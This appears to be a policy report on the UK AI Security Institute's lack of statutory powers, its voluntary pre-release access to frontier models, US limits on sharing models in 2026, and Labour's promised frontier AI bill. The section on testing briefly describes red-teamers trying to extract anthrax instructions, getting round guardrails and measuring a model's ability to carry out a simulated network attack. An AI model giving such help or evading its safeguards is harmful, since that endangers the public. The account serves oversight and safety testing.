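# The UK AI Security Institute's lack of statutory powers and the plans for a frontier AI bill

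## What is the AI Security Institute, and what does it mean that it has no statutory basis?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's organisation for testing the most capable AI models and researching their risks. It is a publicly funded part of central government and examines models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before their public release. No Act of Parliament created it, and it has no legal power over those companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel developers to share their models and depends on their goodwill, and that changing this would require legislation.

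"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and "frontier developers" are the companies that build them. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on these developers, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The UK therefore had a well-funded testing body and no law aimed at the companies whose models it tests. Much of the debate about what should happen next uses the phrase "statutory footing", which means that an Act establishes a body or sets out its duties or powers. An Act can do one of these without the others, so it could make AISI permanent without giving it power over anyone.

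### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary announced a taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, the name used in *Nate Burnikell*, the UK government's official biography of one of its early members. It later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November 2023, when Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce's research team became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, and that work stayed with policy officials.

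*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the new body's purpose. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where the institute was first based, published the document as a command paper, which ministers can present to Parliament without a vote. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast progress in AI. DSIT listed three jobs for it: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information "on a voluntary basis" between developers, governments, researchers and the public.

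DSIT wrote, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests or certify any system as safe, and it would take no responsibility for decisions about release. The lack of powers was therefore deliberate. It was also defensible at the time, because most testing of the leading models happened inside the companies that made them, and DSIT argued that governments had to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, but DSIT could say only that it would seek the same access for the institute.

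Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, changed the name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said the new name better matched what the team had always worked on, meaning risks with security implications such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and discrimination were a matter for other parts of his department. He somewhat overstated the continuity, because in 2023 DSIT had made "societal impacts", including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of four areas for early evaluations. Kyle also announced a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Parliament's only part in the change of name, the narrower stated remit and the new team was to receive his statement.

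### Size, budget and leadership

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million per financial year, over £15 million for research grants, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. Technical staff are only part of the headcount. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which had hired one of the institute's strategists, said in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that the institute had grown from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in its *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models.

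The budget figures are hard to reconcile. In 2023 ministers said they would maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level every year to the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. At £66 million a year, that would last a little over three and a half years. In October 2026 John Healey, the present chancellor, added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury gave this as a single sum, which does not translate directly into a new annual budget, so the institute's own figure of £66 million remains the best guide to its annual spending.

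The institute's leadership changed in the second half of 2026, so the June version of its website is a poor guide to who runs it. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI and helped to set up the institute, replaced him in August, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, as the technology news site UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The article describes both men as joining the organisation, but this is wrong, or at least misleading, about Burnikell, who had worked there since it was a taskforce, most recently as deputy director of its research unit.

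Jade Leung had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). When de Zoete and Burnikell published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, the institute's website introduced both as its directors, but Burnikell's official biography lists him as chief strategy officer.

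### The legal forms of a public body

British public bodies take many legal forms. The simplest is a unit inside a department, and AISI is one. Within DSIT it was a directorate, a division under a senior official, with no legal identity separate from the department's. Any contract AISI makes is legally a contract with the government.

An executive agency is slightly more separate from its department. It has its own chief executive, its own accounts and a published framework for its dealings with ministers, but it is still legally part of the department. Building Digital UK, which subsidises broadband in places that the market does not reach, was an executive agency until the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned it into a directorate in 2025. The government announced the change on 13 October and it took effect on 1 November, less than three weeks later, according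 to the department's *DSIT accounting officer system statement 2026* (2026).

Some bodies work at arm's length from ministers even though no Act of Parliament established them. One is the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office. John Major set it up in 1994 by announcing it to the House of Commons, and a later prime minister could close it in much the same way.

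A statutory regulator, by contrast, has powers from Parliament that bind other people. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can demand information from a company, inspect its premises, order it to stop using personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A body can also have its own Act without regulating anyone. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, exists under a 2022 Act and has no power over what companies do. Putting AISI "on a statutory footing" could therefore mean making it more like ARIA or more like a regulator such as the Information Commissioner's Office, and someone could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

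### What ministers can do without an Act, and what they cannot

A directorate can do a lot without specific permission from Parliament. Ministers act on behalf of the Crown, which can do most things an ordinary person can, such as employ people, sign contracts, rent computers, commission research and publish reports. Government lawyers used to call this principle the Ram doctrine, after a 1945 memorandum by Granville Ram, then the government's chief legislative draftsman. Lawyers still dispute how far it extends. Parliament controls each department's total budget through an annual vote, but it does not approve each use of the money.

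All of AISI's work falls within these ordinary powers. It hires researchers, awards grants, tests models that companies give it access to, publishes its findings, and signs agreements such as the research memorandum with Google DeepMind that it advertises on its homepage.

Some statutes do apply to the institute, as they do to the rest of Whitehall. AISI recruits under civil service rules, which require fair and open competition. In 2024 it took a problem to the Civil Service Commission, which polices those rules: the people it wanted were among the most sought-after in their fields. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes that work and points to section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, under which the Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify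 it. That section is a general rule about civil servants and has no bearing on AI companies.

AISI can ask a company for its test results, as anyone can, but it would need legal authority to make the company answer. English courts settled this principle in *Entick v Carrington* in 1765, when they held that the king's messengers had trespassed by searching a writer's house and taking his papers on a secretary of state's warrant, because no law authorised the warrant. Judges had already advised in 1610 that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation. Only legislation could therefore let AISI demand a model or the documents about it, enter a developer's premises, fine the developer or forbid a release.

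Widening the institute's remit is much easier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers. They accept that this goes beyond its present role as a security research body and say it would require "a conscious political decision". It would not require a bill unless ministers also wanted to make anyone use the testers.

### Bills, Acts and regulations

A government that wants new powers over companies normally has to bring in a bill. A minister introduces it in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, where the first reading is a formality. Members debate the principle at second reading, go through the text clause by clause in committee, consider more amendments at report stage and decide on the whole bill at third reading. The bill then goes through much the same stages in the other House. Once the two Houses have settled any differences, the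 King gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an Act. The government lists the bills it plans for each session of Parliament in the King's Speech, but a listed bill may never be introduced. A bill that has not finished by the end of the session usually lapses, though Parliament can agree to carry it over.

A lot of detailed law does not take this route. Acts often give ministers a power to make regulations, which lawyers call secondary legislation, to set details such as thresholds, deadlines and fees. Parliament has less control over these. Depending on the parent Act, either both Houses have to approve the regulations, or the regulations stand unless one House objects, and in nearly all cases neither House can amend them. Courts cannot strike down an Act, but they can strike down regulations that go beyond the power in the parent Act.

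Orders in Council, which the king makes on ministers' advice, can serve a similar purpose. After Sunak created DSIT in early 2023, the government used one to settle the legal responsibilities of the new departments. The order, whose title begins *Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), used powers in the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 and came into force that May.

Ministers cannot issue regulations for frontier AI developers unless an Act gives them the power to do so. By early December 2026, Parliament had passed no Act aimed at these developers, so ministers could at most look for a power in an Act passed for another purpose.

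### The abolition of DSIT

In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department to which AISI belonged. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet dated 22 July, sets out how the department's responsibilities were divided. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI were to go to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

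Parliament did not vote on whether AISI should move or continue. The House of Lords received a written statement about the changes, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *What does the new Government mean for R&D?*, and the campaign was still waiting the next day for details of where individual parts of DSIT had gone. British prime ministers usually rearrange departments this way. In October 2025, for example, Keir Starmer gave the Cabinet Office overall responsibility for digital identity in *Machinery of Government* (2025), a two-paragraph statement to Parliament that was "effective immediately".

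The Institute for Apprenticeships and Technical Education, by comparison, was set up by statute, so ministers needed an Act to take over its work. The *Institute for Apprenticeships and Technical Education (Transfer of Functions etc) Act 2025* transferred its functions, property, rights and liabilities to the secretary of state, and the institute closed. A government can still close a statutory body, but it has to defend the closure in both Houses and win the votes. Much of the institute's work then passed to Skills England, an executive agency, which the government moved from one department to another later the same year without an Act.

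The reorganisation brought AISI closer to the prime minister, and three months later the chancellor gave it more money. But little would have stopped a prime minister with less interest in AI testing from closing the institute in the same fact sheet. In 2023 DSIT had called the institute's predecessor "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem", and DSIT itself lasted less than three years after that.

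Reorganisation also imposes costs on the units involved. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop called abolishing DSIT a mistake. She said such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, pay alignment and lost productivity. She was writing about the whole department and gave no figure for AISI. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee was still asking three secretaries of state where DSIT's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

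The position of the Information Commissioner's Office was also uncertain. In the days after DSIT was abolished, nobody outside government knew which department would sponsor it, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. But its powers come from data protection legislation, so it could continue investigating and fining companies whichever department sponsored it. AISI has no statutory powers to take from one department to another. Its staff, budget and relationships with developers all depend on continued support.

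### Independence and accountability

AISI's position inside a department also means that its director answers to a minister through the civil service. No Act sets the institute's priorities, gives its director job security or obliges it to publish its findings, so a minister could have a report held back without breaking any law on AISI. This doesn't imply that any minister has done so. When DSIT wrote in 2023 of evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", it meant independence from companies, not from ministers.

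In practice the institute has been close to ministers. Leung held her posts at the institute and in Downing Street at the same time, and the institute jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release about the AI minister's plans. This closeness has some advantages. DSIT argued at the outset that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A body at arm's length might find that knowledge harder to get. According to the October press release, AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which also seems easier to do from inside government.

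MPs can question the AI minister, select committees can call officials to give evidence, and the department's most senior civil servant has to account for AISI's spending. But AISI has no specific duty to report to Parliament. By contrast, the 2022 Act requires ARIA's accounts to go before Parliament, so MPs get a separate volume, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). DSIT's annual report covers AISI's work for the same period, alongside broadband and the UK Space Agency.

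### Which department holds AISI now

The institute is probably now part of the Cabinet Office. The July fact sheet lists the Cabinet Office as its destination, and the Cabinet Office has since issued the announcement of Leung's new role and the October press release. However, in October 2026 the description attached to the institute's homepage still described it as a directorate of DSIT, and on 1 December the foot of its pages still placed it "within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology". That department had ceased to exist four months earlier, so the site had probably not been updated.

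The government wrote in July that the institute "will move" but gave no date. It also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with core Cabinet Office functions. The office contains a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce. Dunlop describes responsibility for AI as shared between that office and the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet places the new taskforce in the office and AISI in the Cabinet Office, but doesn't explain how the two will work together.

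Ministerial responsibility is more divided between departments than the institute is. Burnham's cabinet has no technology secretary, as Government Technology noted in *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works from the Cabinet Office but also has responsibilities in the business department, and both departments are named on his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

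## How does the institute get access to models without legal powers?

AISI gets access to models before release because developers agree to provide it. They do so under public promises dating from November 2023 and private arrangements between AISI and individual companies. A company that abandoned its public promises would not break British law. Early access was slow to begin with, then became fairly routine. It came into doubt in September 2026, when Anthropic released a powerful model that AISI had not tested and the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers.

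### The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The governments encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but the declaration put no duty on companies.

The British government, as chair of the summit, announced the agreement on testing a day later in a separate statement. A smaller group of governments had met companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The governments and companies agreed that governments and developers should both take part in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. But no company promised to hand over a particular model, allow a minimum period for testing, or wait for the results.

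At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the more detailed Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess the risks of its models, including before deployment, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. However, every company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

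The Seoul wording on outside testing is much weaker. Under it, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", whether from independent testers, their home governments or other bodies those governments think suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, which is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An American company could therefore keep all its Seoul commitments without giving AISI access to any model.

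### Agreements with companies and the American institute

The British government has also signed memoranda of understanding with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These memoranda record what both sides intend and are not legally binding. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda are mostly about using AI in public services and the wider economy, but they also cover cooperation on security. Google DeepMind's memorandum with AISI, from December 2025, is about joint research. The terms for testing a particular model, such as how much notice AISI gets and what it must keep confidential, are generally not public.

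AISI's other route to the companies was its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their institutes would develop common methods and carry out at least one joint test. That August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings in November and December 2024, when customers were already using both models.

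Joint testing appealed to companies because they could deal with two governments in one exercise. It also made AISI's access depend partly on good relations with the US government. That dependence mattered little in 2024 but a great deal in 2026.

### A pre-deployment test from offer to publication

A test begins when a developer tells AISI that a model is nearly ready and offers access to it. The developer also sets the release date, so in practice it decides how long the testers have. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that companies were pressing AISI to explain how long its tests would take and how it would give feedback. In their joint reports later that year, the British and American institutes acknowledged that they had worked with limited time and resources.

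The developer also decides how much access to give. At the most limited level, AISI uses the model much as a customer would, with all its safeguards on. This shows what an ordinary user might get out of it, but can badly understate what the model can do. For deeper access, a company can supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, or turn off some of the separate filters that screen questions and answers. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI helpful-only models, unpublished details of its safeguards and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors.

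Some tests involve repeated attempts to get a model to give dangerous information. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the institute trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and using a custom algorithm when it refuses. Other tests measure what a model can do by itself. AISI has built a simulated attack on a computer network that takes 32 steps to complete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI reported in April 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts.

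AISI gives its findings to the company privately, often with suggested fixes. The company can retrain the model, strengthen a filter, delay the launch or carry on as planned. OpenAI said in its 2025 account that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering changes. These reports look like the clearest benefit of the voluntary system, though the public mostly has to rely on companies and ministers to learn which flaws were fixed.

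Test results usually come out when a model launches or later. Developers tend to describe outside tests in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, and they choose the wording. AISI publishes some of its evaluations itself, as it did with the Mythos preview, but it knows it needs the companies to give it access to their next models.

The government does not keep a public list of tests either. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied, in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. A company can therefore withhold access without the government telling the public.

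### What happens if AISI finds a serious risk

Another MP asked that month how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might seriously help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied in writing on 14 January 2026 that AI should be regulated "at the point of use", and gave the example of the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector. He also mentioned laws on chemical and biological incidents and AISI's partnership with the companies, but named no power to delay or prohibit a release.

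In June, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same technology with more guardrails for general use. AISI had tested both. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of Lords questions on 16 June, records a peer's complaint that AISI had found ways around the guardrails before launch, including ways to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The minister did not dispute this, and said the institute had tested the models and the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on defending themselves.

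The exchange is a fair example of what the government can do when it is worried about a model, which is to tell the developer and warn everyone else to prepare. The release was not necessarily reckless, because AISI has long found ways around the safeguards of the systems it tests, and Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before launch.

### The testing record up to the summer of 2026

The Bletchley promises produced little access at first. In April 2024, almost six months after the summit, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI anything close to pre-deployment access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult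 to implement. Anthropic nonetheless gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch that June, and the joint tests with the American institute followed in the autumn.

AISI's total of more than 30 tested models covers tests before and after release, so it does not show how often the institute had access before release. The total is also imprecise, as Narayan gave Parliament the same figure in October 2025 (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) and in a written answer six months later, on 28 April 2026.

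Narayan went further in the Commons before DSIT was abolished. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, he called AISI one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models. "Engaged with" could mean much less than "tested". In the same session, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that existing law made a number of those cases illegal, but did not say what AISI had examined. A test for weapons or cyber-attack risks might well have missed the problem.

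Still, the record in 2026 was much better than in 2024. AISI tested the Mythos preview in the spring, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their June launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. These models were among the most capable in the world, and all came from American companies.

### American controls on new models

At the start of June 2026, a US executive order provided for a voluntary preview of the most capable models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, American officials would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold would determine which models qualified. AISI could still test a model before its public release, but only after American officials had seen it.

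On 12 June the US Department of Commerce went further and barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. The department eased the restrictions on 26 June and lifted them a few days later.

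AISI had finished its pre-launch tests before the ban, but the ban's wording seems to have covered the institute's British staff too. The ban showed that the US government could cut off foreign access to a model at very short notice, even if the developer was willing to provide it.

### The release of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released its next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. It made Fable generally available and limited Mythos to approved organisations. According to Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026), the two share an underlying model, but Mythos retains its full cyber and biological capabilities for specialist research. AISI could presumably use Fable like any other customer once it was on sale, but the capabilities it most needed to measure were in Mythos.

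The Financial Times reported about a week later that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch, and called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. Given the complaints of 2024, that can only be true of the period after early access became normal. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Both claims are hard to check because there is no public list of tests.

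In its launch post, which Jones quotes, Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. The post did not explain why access was restricted. AISI reportedly told the Commons business committee that nobody outside the United States had seen the model before its release. If so, Anthropic had not singled out Britain. The EU's cybersecurity agency was only just beginning to test the older Mythos 5 after months of negotiation.

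It is less clear who made the decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic "declined to submit" the model, which makes it sound like a free choice, but the company's mention of coordination with the US government suggests that officials had at least some say. There was apparently no blanket ban on sharing models with AISI, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after the institute had tested it. The Cabinet Office pointed to that test when journalists asked about Anthropic, and said AISI still worked closely with the company.

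Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more omissions to follow. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years is "unserious". The Next Web, which reported both reactions, suggested waiting for the next launch to see whether this was a one-off decision or a policy.

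On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken until that week to confirm a meeting requested in July, and had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). On 13 October the committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI and also heard from the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

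### The September request and the October reversal

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

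GPT-6 Astra may have reached AISI in time because American officials reviewed it first and finished a few days before launch. If their review runs up to the release date, the same policy leaves AISI no time to test a model before deployment. The White House had made a request, not an order, but a company with government contracts and recent experience of export controls has good reasons to comply.

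On 12 October the British government announced that it had kept its access to models. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government for several weeks, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan added that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that newspapers treated this as an American U-turn, and that the Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for it.

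The announcement was good news for AISI but gave few details. The one example Narayan gave Parliament, Gemini 4 Argon, does not show that the disputed access had resumed, because it is a Google model and the September request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He also did not tell Parliament whether American officials would still go first, how long AISI would have before each launch, or whether it would receive restricted models such as Mythos 5.1. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

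### What companies gain, and where the arrangement fails

Companies have had good reasons to cooperate. AISI gives them skilled testers at public expense, who can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks that a private firm would struggle to obtain. The testers can find a flaw before criminals do, and a company can cite the test as evidence that it takes safety seriously. Cooperation also builds some goodwill with ministers who might otherwise regulate. AISI does not pass or fail models, so its findings may embarrass a company but cannot block a launch.

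The main drawbacks for developers are that giving access can delay a release by a few weeks, which matters when competitors release models every month, and that deep access means showing outsiders how the safeguards work. Developers also have to trust the institute's own security. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, after an incident in its own testing that year, AISI had stopped the relevant activity, investigated and published its findings. For most of 2025 and 2026, the leading companies evidently thought giving access was worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

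Voluntary cooperation works less well when the company and the institute disagree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that such cooperation does not guarantee early access, incident disclosure, or any action when "public and company safety assessments differ". Companies also have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide. Developers in China, which the committee names alongside the United States as the main source of the most advanced models, may see little benefit in British goodwill.

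The trouble in September was different because a developer's own government can object even when the developer wants to cooperate. The access power the committee has since proposed would give AISI a legal right to access companies' models, but American companies would still have to obey a US export ban. Some people also argue that legislation would make developers less willing to share their models. For now, AISI's access depends on both the developers and the US government. In autumn 2026, ministers needed several weeks of diplomacy to keep access that had been close to routine in the spring.

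## What did Labour promise in 2024?

Labour promised in its manifesto for the July 2024 election to put binding rules on frontier developers. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, also promised that AISI would get its own legal status. Ministers usually mentioned the two plans together. But by the end of 2024, Kyle was describing the binding rules as little more than the companies' existing voluntary commitments written into law.

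### The Conservative position

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of planned policy) that the Conservative government published in March 2023, left AI to existing regulators. Each would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within its own field. Ministers proposed no new legislation, although the law firm Wiggin noted that they might later put regulators under a legal duty to consider the principles, which would not have applied to AI companies.

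By February 2024 ministers had partly changed their minds. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to the consultation on its white paper, says it is still best to regulate most AI according to its use. But it also says that the most capable general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that existing law often misses the companies that make them. In its example, an imaginary accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which has built it on a foreign company's model. If the tool discriminates against a job applicant because of the model's training data, the law tends to hold the firm responsible, or at most the supplier.

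Ministers therefore argued for future "targeted binding requirements" on a small number of developers. They suggested choosing these developers based on the computing power used to train their models and the models' results in tests of risky capabilities. The duties might include disclosing information about training data, managing risks and meeting corporate governance standards.

But the Conservatives would legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". They would first have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively, conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and be confident that new rules would not unduly hold back innovation and competition. By the time of the election, the two main parties disagreed mostly about when to legislate, and the Conservatives had published more detail than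 Labour about what a law might contain.

### The manifesto and the King's Speech

Labour published its manifesto on 13 June 2024. Its sentence on AI, which Computer Weekly printed in full, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) pointed out the same day that Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant. The sentence also did not specify what those companies would have to do. A manifesto pledge has no legal force, but by convention the House of Lords does not vote down a bill at second reading if the governing party promised it in its manifesto.

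In opposition, Kyle had made more specific proposals, none of which appeared in the manifesto's sentence on frontier developers. He wanted companies to report plans to train models above a certain capability level, test those models under independent oversight and protect them with strong information security. In February 2024 he proposed a statutory code that would require companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The AI newsletter Transformer reported just after the election that he had also said Labour would put AISI on "a statutory footing".

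In the King's Speech on 17 July, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" so that developers of the most powerful AI models would have to meet certain requirements (UK government, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). It did not specify the requirements. Many people had expected a full AI bill, according to Euronews (2024).

The wording committed ministers to very little. By saying "seek to", they promised only to try, and "appropriate" let them decide later what kind of law they wanted. In the previous sentence, on employment rights, the government said it "will legislate", and the official text names that bill in square brackets but names none for the sentence on AI.

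AI was also missing from the list of bills in the background notes to the speech. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024) called this odd, because the reverse was true of data protection and cyber security, whose bills were in the notes but not in the speech. The government planned more than 35 bills, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), so lack of room does not explain the omission.

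Naming a bill in the speech would have given MPs and companies something definite to ask about, with the end of the parliamentary session as an implied deadline, although governments do sometimes drop named bills. Without a named bill, ministers could keep the speech's promise by holding a consultation or adding a few clauses to another bill. They could also truthfully say for years that they were still seeking the appropriate legislation.

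The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had a much firmer start. Kyle told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2024 that he had received a classified briefing on cyber security on his first day in office and asked for the bill within a couple of days (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He said the bill would come later in the same parliamentary session.

### Kyle's plan for a bill

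At that hearing, on 5 November, a peer asked Kyle about his priorities for regulating frontier AI. Kyle replied that the manifesto commitment was to put "the voluntary code", which the frontier companies had already signed, on a statutory footing. This was narrower than the manifesto sentence, in which Labour promised binding regulation without limiting it to what the companies had already accepted.

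Kyle said his legislation would put the code into law, so that there would be "a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing". It would also move AISI to arm's length from ministers, which he said would secure its future and make it somewhat more independent.

He repeated the plan the next day at a Financial Times conference. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduces the newspaper's report, in which Kyle called the voluntary agreement "a good code" that was working and said he would present the bill in the current parliament. Tech Monitor, covering the same speech, wrote "the current parliamentary session". A session often lasts about a year, while the parliament elected in 2024 can run until 2029. The newspaper's headline gave the timing as the next year, and Linklaters, in *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety*, also understood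 that Kyle would table the legislation in 2025.

Kyle spent much of that autumn reassuring the industry. He told technology companies that this would not be a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everyone adds an extra measure, Computing reported. On 3 December he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, "I am not changing the voluntary code itself" (*Oral evidence*, 2024). He also wanted AISI's objectives set in statute so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it. In *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, Hersey (2024) took Kyle's comments to mean that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing.

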